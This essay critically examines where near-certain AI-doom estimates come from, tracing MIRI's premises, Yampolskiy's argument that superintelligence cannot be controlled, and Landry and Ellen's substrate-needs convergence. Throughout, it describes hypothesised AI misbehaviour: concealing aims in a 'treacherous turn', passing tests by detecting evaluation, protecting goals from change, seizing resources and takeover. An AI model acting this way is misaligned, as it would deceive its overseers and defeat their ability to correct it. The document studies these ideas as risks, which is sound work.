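The idea of a rapid jump in machine intelligence predates MIRI. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass people, and that we should eventually "expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained in 1965 why the change might be fast. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky, who names Vinge as an influence, later defended an extreme version, in which a single AI could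 overtake the rest of the world before anyone responded.

Vinge also came close to the premise about concealment when he pointed out that a captive AI that thought a million times faster than its keepers could offer them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that a method of controlling AI might seem to work while the AI was weak and fail once it was strong. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

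Wiener had thought about having only one chance, too. His missile machine would have to learn from games because enough experience of real nuclear war "would probably see humanity already wiped out". In 2002, Bostrom made the same point about all threats to human survival. Yudkowsky has since made it central to the case against building superintelligence, most recently in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA probe on Mars that engineers could repair by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks an AI company that plans to correct its superintelligence later is taking the same kind of risk.

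Wiener therefore had versions of at least two of the premises forty years before MIRI existed, and he warned that people might not know when to switch off a fast machine until it was too late. People can clearly arrive at these ideas without Yudkowsky. But Wiener and Turing shared a source, since both refer to Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist who imagined machines taking over. Neither Wiener nor Turing put a probability on extinction, and Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level "for a long time at least".

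### From the premises to near-certainty

Yudkowsky made his fullest case for near-certainty in *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay with 43 numbered points. He takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence for granted and spends most of the essay arguing that people will fail to solve alignment in practice.

He thinks alignment is possible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. Without that textbook, they have to find those ideas before somebody builds a dangerous AI, and they can't learn from a fatal failure. He would settle for a powerful AI that had a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

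MIRI held much the same position in 2025. Its research leadership put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near future. It expected that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle but thought that finding a way might take several generations of researchers, so it wanted a worldwide halt until they succeed. MIRI's near-certainty assumes that companies build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone who expected governments to stop those companies could share that view and still give a low P(doom).

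A person could believe all six premises and still give an estimate of 50%. Yudkowsky's estimate is higher partly because he leaves little room for partial success. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that nearly all the difficulty is in getting any real chance of survivors, and that a team able to do that could probably cut the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort. He made a similar argument in 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, when he told the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that anyone who could guarantee a 90% chance of a superintelligence working could very probably raise it to 99.99999%. Someone who thinks safety is nearly all or nothing, and doubts that developers will achieve it, will give an estimate close to 100%, while someone who thinks a half-understood method might work well enough, or work by luck, will give one nearer the middle.

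Yudkowsky also argues that a careful company could not save the world by building only a weak, safe AI. He expects five other companies to be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. The first would need to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop the others. His deliberately exaggerated example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. An AI powerful enough to do that could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to solve alignment at a dangerous level of ability, on the first try.

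Critics of the essay expect a more gradual process. One proposed raising the stakes a little at a time, with each AI helping people to supervise the next. Yudkowsky asked what such a weak AI could do before a less careful company destroyed the world six months later. The critic answered with safety research, regulation and monitoring. Whether those would be enough depends largely on how fast AI improves and how many companies regulators can control. People who agree about orthogonality can disagree completely on these questions.

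Another reader counted 42 statements in the essay and objected that doom required all of them to be true, which seemed unlikely. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 12%. But many of Yudkowsky's points describe separate obstacles, and humanity has to get past every one. With six independent obstacles and an even chance of getting past each, humanity's chance of survival would be less than 2%. Each calculation fits part of the case. The premises in the table are more like the reader's statements, because any false one offers a possible way out, while the technical problems of alignment are more like obstacles. A near-certain estimate requires great confidence in the premises as well as a long list of problems.

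MIRI's near-certainty is also newer than its premises, all of which were in print by 2014. In 2013 the institute still hoped to solve the problem itself. In 2018 Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, wrote his friends a list of reasons for not being extremely pessimistic, which he later published as *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment*. One reason was that Yudkowsky and Soares felt "pretty good" about MIRI's research. When he published the list, Bensinger said he would now remove that reason. By then Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think their research had failed.

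MIRI's failure to solve alignment probably contributed to its researchers' near-certainty, and outsiders can't easily check how much that failure should count. Someone who becomes nearly certain of doom because MIRI worked on alignment for two decades without success is relying on MIRI's account of its own work. They are also assuming that its researchers were good enough, and tried enough approaches, for their failure to be evidence about the problem. Another group might have succeeded, or failed for different reasons.

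Two people can also give similar estimates while disagreeing about important steps. Andrew Critch, who once worked at MIRI and later put his P(doom) at 85%, wrote in reply to *AGI Ruin* that perhaps 15% of teams developing AGI would destroy the world more or less immediately, whereas he took Yudkowsky's figure to be 90% or higher. Critch thought much of the remaining danger came from people using AI in desperate, unsafe ways to stop rival projects. Yudkowsky thought a responsible team might have to do something close to this. The disagreement suggests that Critch had examined the case for himself, despite his history with MIRI.

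### How the arguments reached other people

From 2006 to 2012 MIRI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky started with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It introduced scientists and investors to MIRI's concerns, but many were not persuaded. The speakers included Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became one of their first investors.

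From 2009, people could learn Yudkowsky's ideas in much more depth on LessWrong. Many readers, including Connor Leahy, came to AI risk through his hundreds of essays on reasoning. MIRI also invited people to work with it temporarily, as visiting fellows (Roman Yampolskiy was one) or at research workshops. By 2013 it was trying to hand over community building to the Center for Applied Rationality. A person could therefore spend years among people who took MIRI's premises seriously without working for MIRI.

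People this close to MIRI did not always agree with it. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, talked to the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on a nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence*. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained parts, such as a vision system, that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky replied that he would be basically happy to use such a part if it didn't make decisions, and that he worried far more about systems that could rewrite themselves. Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to design for safety from the start. Amodei heard MIRI's case from Yudkowsky in person, and his published estimate is still only 25%. An outsider who leaves out people like him and looks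 only at those who accepted MIRI's argument will overestimate how well it survives scrutiny.

*Superintelligence* brought most of the premises to readers who had never visited LessWrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had known each other since the early days of online transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve humans through technology. They co-wrote a paper on AI ethics, and the book cites Yudkowsky repeatedly. MIRI in turn adopted Bostrom's terms, and Yudkowsky's 2008 warning about control methods appeared in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. A scientist who believes he got the argument from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, may therefore have got part of it from MIRI. He would not have got near-certainty from the book, because Bostrom gives no such estimate and titles his central chapter "Is the default outcome doom?"

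MIRI also shared donors with the groups around it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, went to meet him and became one of MIRI's main donors. In 2012 he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, and in 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark and three others. Through Tallinn, MIRI's arguments could easily reach both organisations. But the people he funded did not always agree with MIRI. He also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders are far more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

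Later writings made the case for near-certainty itself better known. More than 150 posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum link to *AGI Ruin*, some to dispute it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a wider public. According to a review in Lawfare, they spend little time on when AGI will arrive, but they call the coming disaster "horribly straightforward". The book came out in September 2025, so it could easily be the source of estimates given since then, but not of those from Yampolskiy, Leahy and Tegmark, which came earlier.

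### Did nobody else write the list?

Yudkowsky doubts that other people would have produced the case without him. In *AGI Ruin* he says he worked it out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into it. He adds that a true peer could have written the essay before he did, "which nobody apparently did". By then he had spent 21 years on the problem, while other members of the effective altruism movement had spent about seven.

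If he is right, people who now give the reasons in *AGI Ruin* for their own near-certainty probably learned many of them from him or his circle. He has a motive to make this claim, because it makes him look uniquely perceptive. But his case for doom would be stronger if several people had found the same problems independently. He also treats their absence as bad news and writes that he tried very hard to train a replacement. These points make his claim somewhat more credible.

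It is still weak evidence about what other people knew. When a reader questioned the phrase about the null string, Yudkowsky softened it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs" and named Vinge and four other writers who had told him the subject was important. Another reader suggested that researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra could have written a similar list but had better things to do. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might have known it all and been unable to write it clearly, though he was not hopeful.

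Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied that he had made his own, somewhat similar list of AI risks. He said he had been consistently more pessimistic than Yudkowsky until recently, and pointed to a 2004 message in which he argued against MIRI's plan to build a safe AI. Dai judged MIRI's ideas for himself, but he was not isolated from them, since he sent that message to a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. He also put the chance of a good outcome at around 20%, so he was not near-certain of doom.

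Yudkowsky's remark is most useful for judging people whose reasons closely match his, such as the need for a pivotal act or for success on the first critical try. It is safer to assume that they got those reasons from MIRI's work unless they can show that they held them before encountering it. The remark is much less relevant to anyone who claims that a superintelligence can't be controlled even with unlimited time, because Yudkowsky explicitly declines to make that claim.

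## Did Roman Yampolskiy reach his estimate by his own route?

Yampolskiy reached his estimate only partly by his own route. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence even in principle. He worked towards that claim for years, and MIRI rejects it, so he is unlikely to have copied it from Yudkowsky. But a machine that nobody controls might still leave people alone, or even look after them. To get from loss of control to extinction, Yampolskiy needs premises about what such a machine would want, and he probably learned those from MIRI and people close to it.

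### From poker bots to MIRI

Yampolskiy started in computer security, and for his doctorate he studied the safety of online casinos, where poker-playing programs (bots) had begun to appear among the human players. He told Triggernometry (2026), a British interview show, that he first worried about bots colluding to cheat people. As the bots improved, methods for detecting them did not always keep up. He concluded that "there is no safety" when he imagined the same contest continuing as bots reached human ability and then surpassed it.

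This would be a route to concern about AI risk that doesn't depend on MIRI, and it is partly plausible. Poker bots pose as human players, and their makers have a reason to improve the disguise each time a casino detects one. But a bot that wins money unfairly doesn't threaten anyone's life, and Yampolskiy says his early concern was "nothing like what we're talking about today".

The dates don't support the view that Yampolskiy reached his estimate independently. He took a post at the University of Louisville in August 2008, according to his profile at SPIE, an engineering society. That year he was still publishing on how to recognise malicious programs from their behaviour. By his own account on the Future of Life Institute's website, he was a fellow of MIRI in 2010 and a research advisor in 2012. The oldest of his own papers on superintelligence that he cited in 2012 are from 2011. He seems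 to have published nothing on the subject before his time at MIRI, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with his later ones.

Yampolskiy's early papers show his close contact with MIRI. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) proposed a new branch of engineering to make advanced AI safe. Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and the institute issued its own edition of the paper. The paper cites at least six works by Yudkowsky, along with a 2005 message about confining AI that Michael Vassar, later the institute's president, sent to a mailing list Yudkowsky had founded. Few people outside that circle are likely to have known the message existed. Yampolskiy also published his own paper on confinement in 2012, as part of the same discussion.

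MIRI had an even larger part in his next major publication. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed proposals for dealing with the danger, from regulation to safer designs, and MIRI published it as a technical report. Kaj Sotala had been a MIRI researcher, an earlier draft listed MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, as a third author, and many LessWrong readers commented on drafts. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a later version in 2015, and a reader who found it there could easily take it for work from outside MIRI.

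The survey is also some evidence that Yampolskiy was not simply deferring to anyone. It covers more than 250 works, and summarising that many competing proposals gave him a good chance to judge them for himself.

Some of Yampolskiy's funding came from MIRI's circle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), his main statement of the impossibility argument, he thanks Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors, for funding part of his work. He also thanks MIRI's Rob Bensinger for a summary of its research. But he has tenure, and American government agencies have funded him too, so his livelihood didn't depend on agreeing with MIRI.

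### How he changed his mind

In 2012 Yampolskiy wanted much the same thing as MIRI. He and Fox challenged scientists to build AI with "human-friendly values that they provably retain", even as it rewrote itself. They cited three people who thought this was hopeless, Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, who both worked on building AGI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Goertzel and Legg were arguing against MIRI's plans in particular, and Goertzel had titled one of his essays "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". Yampolskiy therefore came across the claim that this was impossible early, in the writings of MIRI's critics.

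In September 2026 Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification, a podcast about the future of civilisation, that it took him "almost a decade" to realise he was not going to control "god-like super machines". He says he first went through the tools that control would require and showed that each was impossible. His publications fit this account. He wrote about the limits of verifying AI in 2017, of explaining it in 2019 and of predicting it in 2020, then combined them in *On Controllability of AI*. A journal version followed in 2022. If he had taken his conclusion from a friend, he would have had little reason to spend years studying these limits one by one.

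Some of the material he used still came from MIRI. In 2012 he and Fox described two problems that Yudkowsky was working on. One came from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. It might prevent an AI from proving that an improved version of itself would be safe. The other was that existing theories of decision-making fail when a decision depends on the decision-maker's own reasoning. They reported these as unsolved problems that people had started to work on. In 2020 Yampolskiy reprinted the passage as evidence that AI is uncontrollable, using MIRI's research agenda to argue that the research could not succeed.

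### The argument step by step

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. To control it, he argues, people would have to predict what it will do, understand its reasons and verify that it will continue to behave well. He thinks people's ability to do each of these has a limit that no amount of effort can remove.

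Yampolskiy argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

Yampolskiy's proof works only against someone who claims to predict everything the machine will do. Safety requires predicting only that it will not do certain terrible things, and a person might manage that without being able to match its cleverest ideas, just as a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. Yampolskiy accepts part of this objection, since he says his proof does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance.

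A neural network's decisions are hard to explain because the network is an enormous table of numbers. A researcher may discover that one number responds to faces, but this tells her little about how the whole network reaches a decision. Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a human to follow. This is probably true, but it is also true of human decisions. Nobody can fully explain why a surgeon moved her hand as she did, yet patients still have good grounds to trust some surgeons more than others.

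For verification, he uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. Other researchers have published related proofs about AI. The usual reply is that engineers only need to build one program that they can check. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but argues that it won't help in practice. About 10,000 people attended a leading machine-learning conference, and at most 100 went to its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first AGI at 1%. If they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance rises to about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of facing an AI that nobody designed to be safe.

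This is a guess about who will build AGI, so it cannot support a claim about what is possible in principle. The guess is also crude, because leading AI companies employ safety researchers (David Duvenaud led a team of them at Anthropic) and a conference audience is a poor guide to who will build AGI first.

Yampolskiy then asks what it would mean to control a superintelligence, and imagines telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that its passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes him to the gym without waiting for an order, because he could use the exercise. As the car gets better at looking after its passenger, he has less say in where it goes. Yampolskiy concludes that people can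 have safety or control, but never both in full.

He also argues that perfect obedience is impossible because an AI ordered to "Disobey!" cannot obey without disobeying. The logic is sound, but most passengers would be satisfied with a self-driving car that ignored this one order and followed all the sensible ones.

The last step is that control has to work every time. Yampolskiy compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a serious mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it. He explained on Triggernometry that "if it makes one mistake, it could be the last one". His background in security probably helped him reach this view, since a casino has to close every hole in its software to stop a cheat who needs only one.

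The argument is strongest when he applies it to the way companies make AI today. In 2012 he and Fox could still imagine engineers designing a mind and checking the plans. Companies now train systems on huge amounts of data, then run experiments to find out what the systems have learned. Tests may not show whether a model is safe, because companies retrain or delete the models that fail. The remaining models are good at passing tests, and some may pass by detecting that they are being tested. These are serious reasons to distrust anyone who promises that a superintelligence will be safe.

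### From "no guarantee" to "almost certain"

No complicated machine is perfectly safe, but people use many of them for decades without disaster. Whether superintelligence would be different depends on how likely a fatal failure is and how that likelihood changes over time. The table shows some examples.

| Chance of a fatal failure each year | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
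| 1% | 63% |
| 6.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% in the first year, then half as much each year | 2% |

All four rows describe a technology that nobody can guarantee is safe. The risk would have to be nearly 7% every year to reach the 99.9% within a century that Business Insider attributed to Yampolskiy. If the annual risk stays above some fixed level forever, disaster is eventually certain, as he says. But if it falls quickly enough, humanity will probably survive indefinitely.

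Perpetual motion is therefore a misleading comparison. The laws of physics rule out every perpetual motion machine. Perfect safety is more like a frictionless machine, which nobody can build, although engineers can reduce friction until it hardly matters.

Yampolskiy replies that he expects the risk to persist or grow, because a superintelligence would keep changing and its enemies would keep looking for weaknesses. He also writes that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He puts the burden of proof on his opponents, and told The Great Simplification that he knows of no paper or patent in which anyone even claims to have a way of controlling superintelligence.

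The first reply is the best, but it is a forecast about engineering and politics that no theorem supports. Yampolskiy contradicts the second himself. In *On Controllability of AI* he says that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very useful and "present only a limited degree of risk". He ends by saying that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. If so, the probability of catastrophe also depends on those efforts. The third reply is a good reason not to build a superintelligence yet. It doesn't show that building one would be fatal 99 times in 100, because people had no working design for an aeroplane until shortly before they flew one.

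MIRI had accepted by 2013 that it was impossible to guarantee AI would be safe. In an article that year, which Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI's Muehlhauser warned that researchers could never be completely certain their proofs contained no errors, so even "provably friendly" AI would not be 100% safe. Muehlhauser still thought the research was worth doing and kept working on proofs, whereas the same premise led Yampolskiy to give up on controlling AI.

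By Yampolskiy's account, many of his colleagues seem to accept only this weaker claim. He says some tell him that obviously no software is safe, and ask why he bothers to point it out. He treats this as agreement, but a programmer can agree that all software has bugs without agreeing that superintelligence will kill everyone.

There is a second gap, between losing control and dying. Yampolskiy writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the machine makes the decisions. His example is babies, who have no control over their far more intelligent parents but are much better off with them than without them. When a host on Triggernometry suggested that a superintelligence might keep humans as well-fed pets, Yampolskiy replied, "It could happen." He called this one of the better outcomes, but noted that owners sometimes neuter their pets or have them put down.

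Yampolskiy claims that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, so it is hard to see how he can be almost certain that it would kill everyone. He answers that people can predict a result without predicting the steps. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing.

That is true of chess, where the rules make the two players opponents. Whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent is the question in dispute. Yampolskiy says it might wipe out humans to stop them building a rival, or kill them as a side effect, for example by freezing the planet to run its computers more efficiently. Both suggestions rely on premises about a superintelligence's goals that his impossibility results don't establish.

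### What the 99% measures

In September 2026 Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked Yampolskiy whether he had recently changed his 99% odds of human extinction. Yampolskiy answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to the odds of making a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero. He called it "a general statement", not a percentage in which each nine corresponds to some property of a model. He said that once people build a superintelligence they will be unable to control it, and then it is a matter of time before it "decides to do something with us".

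On this explanation, the 99% is not a P(doom) at all. It is the probability of losing control, on the assumption that somebody builds a superintelligence. The probability of extinction on the same assumption would be

P(extinction, given S) = P(no control, given S) × P(extinction, given S and no control),

where S again stands for "someone builds superintelligence", and the small chance that a controlled superintelligence causes extinction is left out. If Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible, the first factor is 1. The answer is then simply the second factor. A person who accepts his whole impossibility argument and thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone 60% of the time should put extinction at 60%. To reach 99%, she would have to be 99% sure that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be lethal, and Yampolskiy has not published a separate estimate of that.

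Yampolskiy's figure also leaves out the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. When Hagens asked for the odds that someone would, Yampolskiy said the leading companies would probably succeed in 2027. He later explained that AI might begin improving itself around then, and that he didn't know how long it would take to reach superintelligence after that. He wants a permanent ban and thinks the United States and China could agree on one. If he gives a ban a reasonable chance, his unconditional estimate must be well below 99%.

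The explanation also conflicts with his habit of adding a nine for each like-minded person he meets, since an extra nine can't mean anything if the nines measure nothing. Perhaps he was joking, or has become more careful. Either way, nobody should average his number with Hinton's 10–20% or treat it as more extreme evidence than Leahy's 90%.

### Which premises are his own

Yampolskiy's central claim, that no safe AI design exists, contradicts MIRI's, and he quotes Yudkowsky at length on the disagreement. In 2008 Yudkowsky objected that anyone who says a friendly AI is impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute. He pointed out that humans are minds too, and some of them are nice. In 2016 he said that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about solving it. Yampolskiy agrees that people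 should study a problem before they declare it impossible, but says he has done so and that no safe design exists.

Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky do disagree, though partly about words. Yudkowsky once proposed an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He would count it as a success if it worked, whereas Yampolskiy would count it as a loss of control and expects that such an AI would end up replacing present-day humans with different ones. Yampolskiy also blurs the disagreement in places. Yudkowsky says he uses "impossible" only for things he can't yet see how to do, not for things that are provably impossible. Yampolskiy quotes this distinction, then lists two of Yudkowsky's remarks about impossibility among statements by people who deny that AI is controllable.

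The premises about a superintelligence's behaviour have a different history. Most of them appear in Yampolskiy's 2012 paper with Fox. The two wrote that goals favouring human welfare are "a tiny part of the space of possible goals", and that an AI would compete with humans for resources and win. They also wrote that an AI would protect its goals from change, citing Omohundro, who had advised MIRI. They illustrated this with an example from a paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to die. They rejected the economist Robin Hanson's view that people could live well alongside robots that respected property rights, citing an earlier paper by Fox and Carl Shulman, who also worked with MIRI.

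Yampolskiy's wording also suggests that he drew on Yudkowsky. He told Triggernometry that AI would destroy humanity "not because it hates you" but because it wants something else and doesn't care. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that it could use your atoms for something else. The phrase may be common by now, but Yampolskiy had read the original, since he cited that chapter in both 2012 and 2020.

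Yampolskiy uses Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the premise about concealed aims, and also applies it to employees who steal data and spouses who cheat. He and Fox had described the idea two years before Bostrom named it, when they warned that an AI might fake a kind disposition. Yampolskiy may have found this easy to believe because his doctoral work was on programs that pretend to be people. But Yudkowsky had already published a similar warning in the chapter that he and Fox cite.

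| Step | MIRI's position | Where Yampolskiy probably got it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully predict, explain or verify a superintelligence | Agrees that there are no complete guarantees | Mostly his own work, drawing on computer science and security |
| Nobody can control one even in principle | Disagrees | His own conclusion, which critics of MIRI had suggested earlier |
| One serious failure could be fatal | Agrees | Both his security training and MIRI |
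| Human values are very hard to specify | Agrees | MIRI, with additions of his own |
| AI will rapidly go far beyond human ability | Agrees | I. J. Good and other writers MIRI also relied on |
| A superintelligence would be indifferent to people | Agrees | MIRI's circle, with some checking |
| It would seek resources and resist interference | Agrees | MIRI's circle, especially Omohundro |
| It would hide its aims | Agrees | MIRI's circle, perhaps helped by his work on bots |

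Yampolskiy went well beyond his sources on human values. In 2012 he and Fox relied on Yudkowsky's argument that those values have many parts. By 2020 he had added results from economics and philosophy, including Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can combine people's rankings of the options in a way that meets a few reasonable conditions. These results show that no AI could satisfy everyone's values at once, which is also true of governments, but they don't show that an AI couldn't learn that people want to stay alive.

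He has also checked the premise about indifference. In 2020 he, James Miller and Olle Häggström published a paper arguing that an AI might change its goals to bargain better with others. That would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis, because the AI's intelligence would influence its goals. Someone who only repeated MIRI's views would not have looked for such an exception, so his agreement on this premise deserves some weight, though less than if he had thought of the premise himself. There is no similar sign that he tested the claims about resources and concealment before accepting them, and his case for extinction needs at least the claim about resources.

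## Do other impossibility arguments come from outside MIRI's circle?

At least three other arguments that AI can't be made reliably safe differ from MIRI's and draw on ideas from outside its circle. Together they give little support to near-certain estimates. Only one leads to the conclusion that extinction is almost certain, and its supporters have not proved its most important step. The other two concern whether people can ever be sure that an AI is safe, so someone could accept both and still put the chance of doom at 1%.

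### Machines that reshape the world

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, think that even an AI built to protect people would eventually kill them. They call the process "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the material an AI runs on, and its needs are the conditions for maintaining that material and making more of it.

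Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* sets out the steps. An AI that no longer depended on people would consist of many parts, including chips, robots, factories and software. Parts wear out, so it would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new ones. It would also keep changing as it learned new code and built new hardware. Some changes would have unintended side effects, and a few of those would happen to make the parts that caused them last longer or multiply. Those parts would become more common, as resistant bacteria do in a patient who takes antibiotics. Over time, the machinery would produce more and more of the conditions that machinery needs.

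Those conditions are bad for people, who need mild temperatures, water and oxygen. Hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures, oxygen corrodes it, and factories make chips with heat and chemicals that would kill a person. Ellen therefore expects conditions on the planet to drift out of the range people can survive, even if no part of the AI has that as a goal.

In a March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), Landry compared this to the origin of life. Some of the first cells happened to reproduce, without wanting to, and only those left descendants. He expects people to start the process, as companies automate one job after another to keep up with their rivals. After two or three generations, people would have no essential part in making machines, and the change would have been too slow for most of them to notice.

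Instrumental convergence differs because it depends on planning. MIRI's imaginary ball-moving AI removes a person after working out that he is in the way. In Landry and Ellen's account, no planning is needed, and Landry thinks the machines could be a tenth as intelligent as people. He and Ellen therefore don't need MIRI's premises about a rapid jump, concealed aims and the difficulty of instilling values. They also disagree with MIRI's view that an aligned superintelligence is possible in principle.

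Landry told Rutt that the long-term risk was a certainty, and asked whether the chance of catastrophe over the next few thousand years could be lower than 99.99%. Ellen writes that self-sufficient AI "would necessarily converge on causing the extinction of all humans". Both assume that people build self-sufficient machines, though Landry thinks people could still decide not to.

Their time frame is also unusually long. Landry estimates that selection among the machines would take less than 500 years to destroy the living world, and Ellen's longer essay, *The Control Problem*, gives the period as "decades to centuries". Someone who agreed with them completely could still give a low P(doom) for this century. Ellen expects machines to evolve much faster than living things did because machines can copy software almost instantly, make new parts in days or months, and reuse code that people have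 written. But these reasons don't explain why the figure should be 500 years rather than 50,000.

### Could control keep up?

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo divides the argument into nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. Supporters and critics agree that the crux is the fifth step, the claim that an AI would always need more control to keep all its parts in line than any system could have. Petillo does not prove this. When a reader asked where to find the proof, one of the people developing the argument asked for patience and said that readers first had to understand the argument's overall shape.

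A simple model shows why the step matters. Suppose that harmful parts multiply by a factor g each year, and that the AI finds and removes a fraction r of them. After t years their number is

N(t) = N(0) × [g(1 − r)]ᵗ.

If g is 1.1 and the AI removes 20% a year, the factor is 0.88 and the harmful parts die out. If it removes 5%, the factor is 1.045, and after 300 years there are about half a million times as many as at the start. Natural selection operates in both cases, so Landry and Ellen have to show that r will be too low for at least some harmful parts, whatever the AI does to remove them.

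Ellen's best reason is that error correction is a form of selection. An AI that removes every harmful part it can detect leaves the undetectable ones to spread. He adds that monitoring a piece of code takes more code, which also has side effects. These are good reasons to expect some harmful parts to escape correction. But their effects would have to become enormous to kill everyone, and enormous effects are easier to notice. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are easy to measure, but countless other conditions matter too. Even so, an AI trying to keep people alive could monitor their health, and would notice a problem before it knew the cause. It might then be too late to reverse the damage, but no one has proved that it would be.

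In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic pointed out that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures, using backups that cancel small errors. A defender cited the Boeing 737 Max. A panel blew out of one in flight, even though two fatal crashes had already led to closer checks. This shows that careful organisations still make mistakes, but not that the mistakes build up until everyone dies. The plane landed safely and inspectors checked the others. A better reply is that aircraft software doesn't rewrite itself, whereas an AI that keeps learning would give its monitors new problems indefinitely.

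Another critic argued that an aligned AI with no rivals would foresee this danger and avoid it, perhaps by designing a more robust successor. Ellen accused him of "attributing a magical quality" to error correction and said the burden of proof was his. Placing the burden on him is fair if he wants people to build such an AI. But anyone who calls extinction certain has a burden of proof too, and Landry and Ellen have not met it.

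A third critic cited India's cows, which Hindus have protected for many centuries although people could gain by eating them. A culture can apparently resist this kind of pressure for a long time. The reply was that almost every machine would have to show the same restraint, because the few that didn't would spread. This raises the question of control again, since the restrained majority might be able to stop the others.

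### Where Landry and Ellen's argument came from

Landry seems to have started outside MIRI's circle. Ellen, who was already running AI safety research programmes, describes him as an outsider whom few people in the field knew, and says Landry's confidence put him off when he first read a draft. Landry's view of AI is also part of a broader view of technology that does not obviously draw on Yudkowsky. He thinks all technology is toxic to some degree, because it moves materials in one direction, from mines to landfill, while living things recycle them.

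However, the argument took its present form in contact with writing on alignment. Its name echoes "instrumental convergence". By 2023 Landry was discussing the orthogonality thesis and using the abbreviation APS, which Joseph Carlsmith had introduced for the kind of advanced AI he thought most dangerous. Ellen builds *The Control Problem* around quotations from Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays that includes Petillo's, is for readers who already know the alignment problem as Yudkowsky describes it. Showing how much Landry had worked out alone would require a dated draft from before this contact.

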